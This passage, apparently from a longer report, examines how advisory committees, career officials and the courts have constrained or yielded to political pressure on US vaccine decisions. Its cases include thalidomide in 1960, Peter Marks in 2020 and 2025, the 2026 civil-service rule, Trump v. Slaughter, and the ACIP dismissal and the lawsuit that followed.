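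The agency approved the vaccine on August 5. Adults aged 50 to 64 got a traditional approval. Because the evidence for people 65 and older was weaker, the FDA gave them an accelerated approval, which requires Moderna to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The committee had endorsed this split, according to *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026). Prasad's letter would have kept the vaccine from both groups.

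### Why the membership survived

Kennedy dismissed all members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but left most of VRBPAC in place. Reuters' *FDA advisers to weigh composition of COVID vaccines for 2026-2027* called the absence of changes a sign of "procedural normalcy".

Paul Offit, a pediatrician and co-inventor of a rotavirus vaccine, received an email on August 28, 2025 thanking him for his service, although his listed term ran to January 2027. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had been Kennedy's most vocal critic on the committee. The health department said he was one of a dozen members of eight FDA panels whose terms as special government employees had expired. *Prominent Critic Of RFK Jr. Blocked From FDA Vaccine Committee* (Roubein, 2025) reported that his term was originally due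 to end in January 2025 and that he had agreed to stay for two more years at an FDA official's request. His term may therefore have formally expired, as the department said, but that does not explain why nobody approved the extension. No other name disappeared from the committee's roster at the time.

Officials do not appear to have explained why they kept the rest. Most likely, they had little to gain from replacing them. ACIP's recommendations shape who gets a vaccine after the FDA approves it, while VRBPAC only advises the FDA. The agency's leaders can also decline to call a VRBPAC meeting, as they did over flu strains in 2025. They were already free to ignore the members' advice, and dismissing them would have caused a public fight.

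Other factors may have played a part. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Kennedy had not followed the proper procedure in replacing ACIP's members, which would have made a second purge riskier but cannot explain the nine months before the ruling. By the summer of 2026, the FDA also had new leaders trying to repair its relations with industry. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary, sought to steady the agency, according to KSL's *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*.

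The committee has nonetheless shrunk. An early 2026 version of FDA's *Roster of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* showed seven vacancies and no permanent chair. For the June flu meeting, FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2026) listed six standing members, one of whom was absent, and five temporary members, including the acting chair. Letting terms expire and filling seats one day at a time gives the agency much of the control that a mass dismissal would, with far less publicity. There is no sign that the agency chose the June panel to get a particular answer, and several of the temporary members had also voted in December 2020.

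On September 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) began recruiting for vacancies across its advisory committees, with a first deadline of November 30 for voting members. Those appointments could change VRBPAC more than anything since 2020. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, leaves open whether filling the seats will change how the agency uses its committees.

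### What a committee can do without controlling its agenda

A committee can help only after the agency has accepted an application for review and called a meeting. When the FDA refused to review Moderna's application, the vaccine advisers never received it and had no chance to object. The Alzheimer's panel could not vote on a rationale that the FDA had not presented to it. Even at a meeting, a member who dislikes the voting question can do little more than abstain, as Kurilla did.

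A public commitment to hold a meeting makes it somewhat harder to cancel. Once the FDA had promised one for COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, canceling it would have been news. The FDA made no comparable promise about boosters, so after losing the committee's vote in 2021, it could authorize them for the general population without consulting the committee again.

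## Career officials: Frances Kelsey in 1960 and Peter Marks in 2020 and 2025

The FDA's career reviewers see every application, while an advisory committee sees only those the agency sends it. A reviewer can therefore stop a product by refusing to approve it, before any outsider has heard of it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics center during the pandemic, promised in 2020 to resign if the government pushed through an unproven vaccine. He kept his job that year, but a new health secretary forced him out in 2025.

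### Kelsey and the 60-day clock

In 1937 about 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before they sold it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so an official could let a drug onto the market by doing nothing.

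However, the clock ran only on a complete application. If a reviewer wrote in time that something was missing, the company had to supply it, and the new submission started another 60 days. The reviewer did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous.

Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The drug was already on sale in West Germany and Britain, and Merrell expected quick clearance. Kelsey and her colleagues thought the company's safety studies were too short and did not adequately explain how the body absorbed the drug. She also thought many of the reports from doctors read more like testimonials than studies. In November, before the 60-day review period ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete.

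In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling in their hands and feet after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell what it knew about nerve damage. She later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because she thought a drug that harmed adult nerves might also harm a fetus. She found each of the company's answers inadequate, and each time the review period started again.

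Merrell's representatives contacted the FDA about 50 times. They complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was unreasonable, and the company's main representative called one of her letters libelous. Her superiors backed her. In November 1961 a German pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

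Kelsey kept the drug off sale by insisting on evidence that the company did not have. She had not predicted the birth defects, but the delay gave doctors elsewhere time to discover them. Her authority had a large gap, because the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with very little supervision. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. The FDA later counted 17 American children with thalidomide injuries, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

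After *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a drug bill that had been struggling for support. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, signed that October, introduced a requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. FDA delay, which had previously let a drug onto the market, now kept it off. This harms patients when the drug is good. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without much improving their quality.

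The pressure on Kelsey was commercial, which limits what her case can show about political pressure. Merrell could call and complain, but it could not dismiss her, and her superiors had no reason of their own to want the drug sold. In 2020 the pressure came from officials above the FDA. The health secretary could have signed an emergency authorization himself, even if reviewers objected.

Kelsey's method also applies to later cases. A reviewer can defend a decision more easily by pointing to missing evidence than by proving harm. The FDA's two-month follow-up rule gave its vaccine reviewers a similar advantage, since anyone could check whether a company had the data.

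### Marks's threat to resign

In August 2020, Marks told Reuters that he would resign if the government authorized a vaccine before anyone had shown that it was safe and effective. He said he had faced no political pressure so far but would feel obliged to leave if that changed, because his departure would signal to the public that something was wrong.

A threat to resign puts pressure on the person who would have to explain the resignation. It has to be public, because otherwise a superior can present the resignation as an ordinary retirement. It also has to be credible. Marks had named in advance the decision that would make him leave, so staying on would have damaged his reputation. As a physician with years of senior experience, he could also expect to find other work.

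The resignation must also hurt the leader more than the decision would help. In the autumn of 2020, most American adults already feared that the White House would rush the FDA. If the government's top vaccine regulator had quit over a vaccine just before the election, he would have confirmed that fear and given people a reason to refuse the product Trump wanted to announce.

Some officials seemed easier to sway. Steven Hatfill, the White House volunteer who campaigned for hydroxychloroquine, proposed that the Justice Department investigate the scientists on the National Institutes of Health's treatment panel. He then wanted someone to "pull Hahn in" and ask him to restore the drug's authorization, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Hatfill thought Hahn was "weak and will fold". Officials with that reputation attract more pressure, even if the reputation is undeserved.

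On September 10, Marks and seven other senior career executives at the FDA published an article in *USA Today* warning that interference could destroy the agency's credibility. They did not threaten to quit, but the joint warning showed that Marks was not alone and that replacing him would not end the objections. *Deccan Herald* described the statement as an unusual step.

Nobody has produced evidence that Marks's threat or the article caused Meadows or others in the White House to change course. Marks never had to carry out the threat because no one asked him to authorize an unproven vaccine. The threat was also too narrow to settle the dispute over the guidance. If the White House had cut the follow-up period from two months to six weeks, Marks would have had to decide whether a vaccine that met the shorter standard counted as unproven. Instead, he helped to get the two-month period published.

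A resignation does not always change a decision. In August 2021 Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, who had written the medical case for the two-month rule, announced they were leaving the FDA. Press reports linked their departure to the Biden administration's plan for COVID-19 boosters, which the White House had announced before the FDA finished its review. The agency authorized boosters for older and high-risk people that September and for all adults in November. Boosters of a vaccine that millions had already taken were easier to defend than a new vaccine just before an election, and the administration could describe the two departures as retirements.

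### Marks's departure in March 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years attacking vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. On March 28 a department official gave Marks the choice of resigning or being fired, according to press reports. Marks wrote to Sara Brenner, then the acting FDA commissioner, that he had been willing to address Kennedy's concerns about vaccine safety but had concluded that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". A department spokesperson replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he did not want to get behind "restoring science to its golden standard".

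Marks later told the Associated Press that he had offered to let Kennedy's team read a federal database of reported vaccine injuries but had refused to let them edit it, because he did not trust them with the data.

His departure was as public as his 2020 threat to resign and made front-page news. Shares in several vaccine makers fell on the next trading day. But Kennedy did not need the public to trust a new vaccine, and many of his supporters were glad to see Marks go. The department could explain the departure briefly, so threatening to resign no longer gave Marks leverage.

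That April, as Marks was leaving, Brenner ordered a delay in the Novavax decision. The timing suggests that his removal made the delay easier, though she might have given the same order if he had stayed.

Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and critic of the FDA's COVID-19 vaccine policy, took over Marks's post in May 2025. He left in late July amid a dispute over the gene therapy Elevidys, returned in August, and had left again by June 2026.

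The staff under him had also changed. The health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA the day before Marks was told to go. It said the cuts would spare reviewers of drugs, devices and food, but reviewers also rely on the people who handle their records and meetings. In June 2025 the agency put Nicole Verdun, head of its gene therapy office, on leave. That November, Prasad announced stricter requirements for vaccines in a staff memo and told those who disagreed with his principles to send him their resignations, so they could no longer influence him by threatening to resign.

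Marks's own record complicates the case for protecting officials like him. As a senior FDA official, he approved Elevidys after the agency's reviewers had found the evidence unsatisfactory. Job security protects an official's decisions, including decisions to accept less evidence than reviewers want. Marks joined the drug company Eli Lilly later in 2025. The prospect of an industry job makes an official's threat to resign more believable, but it also gives critics a reason to question the official's independence from the industry.

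### How easily the government can dismiss career staff

Federal employees gained their job protections in stages. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule that has removed many of those protections, begins with this history. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive hiring but left managers largely free to fire people. From 1912 an agency needed a cause related to "the efficiency of the service" to fire someone, and had to give written reasons and let the employee respond. Veterans gained a right of appeal in 1944, and the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the current system, in which employees can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

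By that account, Kelsey had no right in 1960 to appeal a dismissal to anyone outside her agency, because she was not a veteran. Her superiors' support probably protected her more than the law did.

The 1978 act excluded certain positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character from those protections. A 2024 Biden administration rule limited that phrase to political appointees. The 2026 rule repealed the 2024 rule and created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff whose work influences policy. Agencies still fill these jobs on merit, but they can dismiss the people in them at will, with no appeal to the board. The president decides which positions to move into it, on the recommendation of agencies and the personnel office, according to Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*.

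Trump had first created such a category, Schedule F, shortly before the 2020 election, but Joe Biden revoked it before any agency had used it. The new rule took effect on March 9, 2026. It could eventually cover about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce, according to *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers* (Luhby, 2026). A coalition of more than 30 unions, advocacy groups and others had already sued over the 2025 order behind the rule, and promised to challenge the rule too.

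In early June, Trump ordered the first transfers (Law360, *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*). Agencies had one week to reclassify about 8,000 people (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). Those affected worked in 54 agencies, and about 97% held senior posts (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that up to 816 of the jobs supported federal science.

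Much depends on what counts as influencing policy. An office head who drafts guidance for a whole industry could well qualify, but an FDA statistician who reanalyzes one company's trial seems not to. The personnel office has advised agencies to include staff with discretion over research grants, a fairly broad reading.

Scott Kupor, head of the personnel office, argues that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully but that some "resist or slow-walk" a president's policies because they expect no consequences. The rule bars political discrimination and mass layoffs under the new category, and the office has promised to review what agencies do, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, replied that the government could still use the category to replace experts with loyalists.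 About 94% of the 40,500 public comments on the proposal opposed it.

The FDA's publication of the two-month rule in October 2020 shows why the two sides disagree. Kupor could describe it as career staff working around an elected president. The agency's scientists could answer that they published advice manufacturers already had, and that nobody had ordered them to keep it secret. Under the 2026 rule, an agency would not have to settle who was right before firing a reclassified official for such a publication.

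Whistleblowers in the new category also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel, the outside investigator Rick Bright turned to in 2020. According to National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a critical commentary, they must instead take complaints like his to their own agency, where the general counsel or the agency head would decide them. Under this rule, the health department would have judged Bright's complaint against its own leaders.

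Marks left almost a year before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain his removal. He probably gave up much of his chance to contest that removal by resigning instead of waiting for the department to fire him, since an employee who resigns generally has to show that the agency forced the resignation before appealing.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on a different group of officials, those who run agencies that Congress had tried to keep independent. Six of the nine justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down that limit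 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him so that voters know whom to blame.

The president could already dismiss the FDA commissioner before the ruling, but the ruling weakens proposals like Hahn's to make the FDA independent of the health department. Congress could still separate the FDA from the department, which would stop a health secretary from overruling the commissioner. But it probably could not prevent the president from firing the commissioner, because the FDA issues binding rules and enforces them against companies, and the Court treats both as executive power.

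The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures that agencies must follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A law requiring the FDA to publish its evidence or hold an advisory committee meeting before authorizing a vaccine would therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one protecting the commissioner's job.

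The Court did not say whether its reasoning applies to career staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and that the Court had made no exception for civil service protections. Employees who can still appeal depend on a board whose members the Court had already allowed Trump to remove, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

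The government lost the first major test on October 26, 2026, when Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and daughter of the former FBI director James Comey (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). She had received "outstanding" ratings for years, and the department had given her no reason for firing her. Citing *Slaughter*, the department argued that the Constitution lets the president remove prosecutors for any reason or none. Furman answered that *Slaughter* did not apply to lower-ranking officers like her, and that Supreme Court decisions going back almost two centuries let Congress protect them (ABC News, *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*).

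The department said it would appeal. If it wins, the president could claim the power to dismiss even career staff outside the new category. Comey's victory included back pay but not reinstatement, because she had taken another job in December 2025, five months after her dismissal.

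## The dismissal of the CDC's vaccine advisers in 2025 and the court case

Outside advisers have less job protection than career officials. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, on June 9, 2025, about ten weeks after his department forced out Peter Marks. He left most of the FDA's vaccine committee in place. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended the appointments of most of ACIP's new members, and by mid-November the committee had still not met.

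### What depends on ACIP

Once the FDA has approved a vaccine, ACIP advises on who should get it. Work groups review the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC director adopts, changes or rejects its recommendations, according to the government's lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*. The adopted recommendations make up the CDC's immunization schedules.

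Congress has written the committee into several laws. Brian Murphy, the federal judge in Boston who heard the case against Kennedy, went through them in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

- Private health plans must generally cover vaccines that ACIP recommends, at no cost to the patient.
- The Vaccines for Children program, which provides free vaccines to low-income children among others, buys from a list that ACIP establishes.
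- Medicaid and veterans' health benefits follow ACIP's recommendations.
- A federal program compensates people injured by certain vaccines without a lawsuit against the doctor. To qualify, a vaccine generally needs a CDC recommendation for routine use in children or pregnant women.

In some states, pharmacists may give only vaccines that ACIP has recommended, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. A committee vote can therefore determine whether patients get an approved vaccine free and whether they can get it at a local drugstore.

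### The changes of 2025 and January 2026

Kennedy first bypassed ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On May 27, 2025, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The agency dropped the recommendation for pregnant women but kept the vaccine on the children's schedule under "shared clinical decision-making", which means that the doctor and the patient or parent decide case by case. Under a routine recommendation, a doctor vaccinates unless there is a reason not to.

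Two weeks later Kennedy dismissed the members, and two days after that he named the first replacements. Choosing a member had usually taken about two years, during which the CDC sought candidates widely, collected references and financial disclosures, and had a steering committee review the applications. Kennedy also removed medical societies' representatives from the work groups, calling the societies special interest groups.

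The new panel changed three sets of recommendations that year. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccination to shared decision-making for adults as well as children. In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave the decision on hepatitis B vaccination, including the birth dose, to parents when the mother has tested negative for the virus.

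A CDC director could have rejected any of these votes. Susan Monarez, whom the Senate had confirmed in July, had held the post for less than a month when the White House dismissed her on August 27. She told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had demanded that she commit in advance to approving every ACIP recommendation, whatever the evidence, and that she dismiss career officials responsible for vaccine policy. She said she had refused both demands. Kennedy had already denied to another Senate committee that he had asked for advance approval. By his account, he told her to resign after he asked whether she was trustworthy and she said no. The White House said she was not aligned with the president's agenda.

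Monarez and Kennedy were describing private conversations, so the public has to choose between their accounts. Monarez's account fits the timing, because the panel was due to vote within weeks, and several senior CDC officials resigned in protest on the day of her dismissal. But she had just lost her job and had reason to present the dispute as one of principle. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director, and under him the CDC adopted the panel's September and December votes.

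On January 5, 2026, O'Neill cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered the health department to "FAST TRACK" a comparison with other countries' schedules. The new schedule limited some vaccines, including those against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), to high-risk groups and moved others, such as those against flu and rotavirus, to shared decision-making. O'Neill cited talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. The recommendations came from the heads of the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

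ACIP played no part in this change either. By then Kennedy had chosen every member, so distrust of the old committee cannot explain why the department bypassed the new one. Even a friendly committee would have had to review the evidence for each vaccine and discuss it in public.

### The ruling of March 16, 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 order. They later added challenges to the new committee, its votes and the January schedule. Murphy, a Biden appointee, issued a preliminary ruling, which depends on whether the plaintiffs are likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided.

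Murphy first found that O'Neill had no authority to rewrite the schedule without ACIP. The government had argued that the schedule was only advice, issued under the health secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states. Murphy answered that Congress would have had no reason to name ACIP in so many laws if the CDC could ignore it. He also quoted a warning Kennedy had posted when the AAP published its own schedule in August 2025, that doctors whose recommendations departed from the CDC's list would not be "shielded from liability". That warning made it hard for the government's lawyers to argue that the list had no legal consequences.

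The government's lawyers also argued that courts could not review the schedule at all. Murphy asked whether that would still be true if the CDC decided that measles was good for people and sponsored lunches where they could catch it. The government's lawyer replied that courts still could not review such a policy. Murphy rejected this argument because the law gives the secretary these powers to prevent disease, and a court can ask whether a policy serves that purpose.

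Murphy also found that the new committee probably violated FACA, the 1972 law on advisory committees. The law requires a committee to be balanced in the points of view represented and in the work it has to do. Courts disagree about whether judges can enforce this requirement, but the appeals court that covers Massachusetts held in 2020 that they can. Murphy relied mostly on the part about the committee's work. ACIP's charter, which Kennedy had signed, requires members with expertise in immunization or vaccines. Murphy concluded that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of the six had joined after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and he assumed that they were qualified, so only four of the 13 he examined met his test.

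Some of the remaining nine had distinguished careers in other fields, such as transplant surgery, psychiatry and emergency medicine. Murphy thought others had too slight a connection with vaccines. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT, had two papers on vaccines in the record, both from the spring of 2025. Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology more than 30 years earlier. Levi later told The Defender, for its article *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, that he did not understand how a judge could think himself qualified to assess this. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead.

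Levi's objection has some merit, since judges are not vaccine experts. But Murphy was comparing the members' records with the government's own written criteria, and he acknowledged that further evidence might show they had more experience. The government had given him little except the short biographies on the committee's website.

Murphy's reading of "balance" is more open to dispute. Supporters of the new committee say the old members all favored vaccines, so adding skeptics made the panel more balanced. Murphy answered that the points of view have to come from within the relevant expert community. That stops a secretary from calling a panel balanced because it includes people who know little about the subject, but it does little for a qualified dissenter whom a like-minded committee has kept out.

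Murphy also ruled against the government because it had departed from its own procedures without explaining why. It had published no notice inviting candidates and had not used the committee's application process. Even on the most generous view, the search took less than four months. Agencies may change their procedures, but the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how they make decisions, requires them to give reasons. Murphy found O'Neill's failure to explain why he had bypassed ACIP unlawful for the same reason, and held that the president's order did not excuse it.

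Murphy denied the plaintiffs relief on the original COVID-19 order because either it was not a final decision or later decisions had replaced it. He called irreparable harm a close question. For the January schedule, he relied on financial harm. Doctors were spending unpaid time explaining the changes to families, medical societies were diverting staff to help them, and neither could recover the cost from the government.

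The judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of the 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. He did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed, forbid the committee to meet, or pick out members who could stay. He wrote that choosing a balanced committee was the agency's job in the first instance.

### The appeal

The government filed its *Notice of Appeal* (Shumate, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) on April 29, six weeks after the ruling, but waited until June to ask the court to expedite the appeal. The medical groups replied that the health department had stalled the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The government is challenging only the suspension of the 13 appointments, so the old childhood vaccine schedule stays in force even if the government wins.

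Woodward and Zorn argue that courts can review only final agency actions with legal consequences, and that appointing an adviser is not one. The committee's recommendations bind nobody until the CDC director adopts them, and an appointment is even further from having legal effect. On this view, only the director's actions could harm doctors, and the AAP has no right to sue over who sits on a committee. They also call the remedy too broad, because Murphy suspended members he had not found unqualified. They warn that his ruling would let judges check the credentials of advisers across the government.

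The 2020 decision that Murphy followed concerned a written policy barring certain scientists from advisory committees. Woodward and Zorn say the decision does not apply because Kennedy never issued such a policy and only made a series of appointments. If the court agrees, an official who remakes a committee without a written rule will be harder to sue than one who publishes a rule.

At the hearing on October 6, 2026, the judges seemed doubtful about Murphy's remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). One judge could not tell what authority the order rested on (Muyskens, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, 2026). *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives the fullest account and quotes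 the transcript, but it comes from a party to the dispute. Murphy used a statute that lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an agency's action, and Barron objected that these appointments had already taken effect.

The same statute lets a court "preserve status or rights" while a case continues, which gives the plaintiffs a partial answer. Another judge, William Kayatta, asked the AAP's lawyer whether the group would be injured if Kennedy's appointees met the next day and adopted exactly the recommendation the AAP wanted. The lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

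Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* suggests that the appeals court had not ruled by mid-November. The government could win on the remedy or on the right to sue, without the court deciding whether the committee was balanced.

### Kennedy's reasons for replacing the committee

Kennedy gave his reasons in *The Wall Street Journal* on the day of the dismissals. He wrote that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become little more than a "rubber stamp" for any vaccine, and he claimed that it had never recommended against one. He also said that the administration could not appoint a majority until 2028 if the existing members stayed.

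The complaint about conflicts has a real history. In 2000 a House committee reported that half of the ACIP members who had voted on guidelines for the first rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing competing ones. But Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Members may also have had conflicts they did not declare, but Kennedy dismissed all 17 without showing which of them had a conflict that affected a vote.

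The claim that the committee never recommended against a vaccine is wrong. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation for that first rotavirus vaccine after reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, and in 2016 it advised against using the nasal spray flu vaccine for a season because it had worked poorly. It also declined to make the HPV vaccine routine for adults aged 27 to 45, citing uncertain benefits and high costs. The committee did recommend most of what it considered, as one would expect of a panel that mostly sees products the FDA has already judged safe and effective, so its approval rate alone cannot show whether its members were too lenient.

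Kennedy's argument about elections is harder to answer. Voters choose the president, who chooses the health secretary, but they do not choose the ACIP members, whose votes commit insurers and taxpayers to large sums. If a new administration has to wait three years to appoint a majority of the committee, the previous one keeps influencing vaccine policy after losing office.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointments of a separate panel on preventive care, whose recommendations insurers must also cover, because the secretary can remove its members at will and review their recommendations. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* relied on a similar idea of accountability.

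Replacing a whole committee also has precedents. In 2021 Michael Regan, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency under Biden, dismissed the members of two scientific committees, and a federal court rejected a challenge from advisers he had removed. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and his wife, Jill Glasspool Malone, ask why no judge suspended a committee after similar changes in other administrations. The most likely reason is how Kennedy chose the replacements. Regan publicly invited nominations and took more than two months to fill the first committee, whereas Kennedy named new members within two days. Murphy did not rule on Kennedy's right to dismiss the old members.

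Kennedy also did not need a new committee to control the policy. By the government's own account, ACIP's recommendations are not binding until the CDC director adopts them, and the president can dismiss the director. The administration could have kept the old members, rejected their advice and publicly explained why. Replacing them let it present its own preferences as the findings of an expert panel, which is the kind of interference that Whelan objects to most. If Monarez's account is right, Kennedy wanted to control both the committee's advice and the director's decision on it.

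Elected officials also made the rules that Murphy enforced. Congress passed FACA and tied insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations, and it can change either law. An administration that thinks unelected experts have too much influence can ask Congress to change them.

### A committee that cannot meet

After the ruling, ACIP had only two members left, too few for a quorum. It had last met in December 2025 and had canceled three meetings by mid-November 2026. According to Jaxen, the next meeting is scheduled for February 24 to 26, 2027.

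The ruling allowed Kennedy to appoint a new committee under the usual procedure, but for months he did not. Matthew Zorn, a lawyer for the government, told the appeals court that the secretary wanted the committee working again but expected any new panel to be "right back in court", according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. Another lawsuit was a real risk, but a public search for qualified members would have removed much of the basis for the ruling. The CDC published a call for nominations on October 30, 2026.

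Some of Kennedy's supporters doubt that the government tried to win the case. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who defends the dismissals, points out in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the government filed no statements about the members' experience and never asked for the order to be paused during the appeal. Malone mentions speculation that officials wanted to avoid a meeting before the November elections. Neither offers direct proof of a motive, and poor legal work or disagreement within the department could explain the same facts.

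The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026, but because of the vacancy, no committee could recommend it. Medicare covers the vaccine for people 65 and older because Congress wrote flu shots into the law. For people aged 50 to 64, coverage depends on their insurer. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 after his insurer told him the vaccine lacked an ACIP recommendation. He could have had a standard flu shot for free, because the older recommendations still apply.

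The delay will continue after the vacancy ends, because private plans get at least a year to add a newly recommended vaccine and don't have to add it in the middle of a plan year. For plans that run from January to December, a recommendation in December 2026 would require coverage from January 2028, and one in January 2027 would require it from January 2029. If the committee first meets in late February 2027, those plans will not have to cover the new flu vaccine until 2029. COVID-19 vaccines are an exception, since the law requires coverage within 15 days of a recommendation.

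Murphy suspended every vote of the new committee, including some that had widened access. One concerned new products against RSV, though insurers still seem to cover them, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

The standstill also hinders the administration's plans. In August Trump gave a health department task force 90 days to propose changes in childhood vaccination, such as splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots. The task force missed its November 8 deadline, according to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*. The task force can publish proposals without ACIP, but under the part of Murphy's ruling that the government did not appeal, the CDC must consult the committee before changing the schedule.

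### What states, doctors and insurers did instead

Scientific advice was the easiest of ACIP's functions for medical societies to replace. The AAP published its own childhood schedule in August 2025, and groups of physicians later wrote guidance on the autumn vaccines for older adults. The University of Minnesota organized a separate project to review the evidence. These groups could draw on many of the specialists who had advised ACIP, and doctors can rely on their conclusions when deciding whether to give a vaccine.

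But they do not have to follow FACA. Their meetings need not be public, and outsiders cannot demand a balanced membership. The AAP also receives money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, according to The Defender. The funding does not show that the AAP's advice is wrong, but people who accepted Kennedy's complaint about ACIP will probably make the same complaint about the AAP.

Groups of states have also issued joint recommendations. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed one alliance in September 2025, and several northeastern states formed another. States can also change by law which vaccines pharmacists may give and which ones some insurers must cover. As of December 2025, eight states required insurers to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum, according to Money Talks News, citing KFF. State insurance laws do not apply to plans in which employers pay workers' medical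 costs themselves, and these plans cover about two-thirds of people insured through a job. A family's access therefore depends on both its state and the parents' employer.

Insurers made the broadest promise. AHIP, their trade group, said its members would cover all ACIP-recommended vaccines without charge through the end of 2027. The promise has no legal force and, like the drug companies' 2020 pledge, relies on a standard set by a public body. It protects patients when the government withdraws an old recommendation, but it does not cover vaccines that the committee has not recommended.

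No state or medical society can take ACIP's place in the Vaccines for Children program, because the law directs the government to buy vaccines from ACIP's list. The program serves about half of American children, including most of those whose parents could least afford to pay. Until a lawful committee votes to add it, a new childhood vaccine cannot become part of the program, even if the FDA approves it and every pediatric society in the country recommends it.

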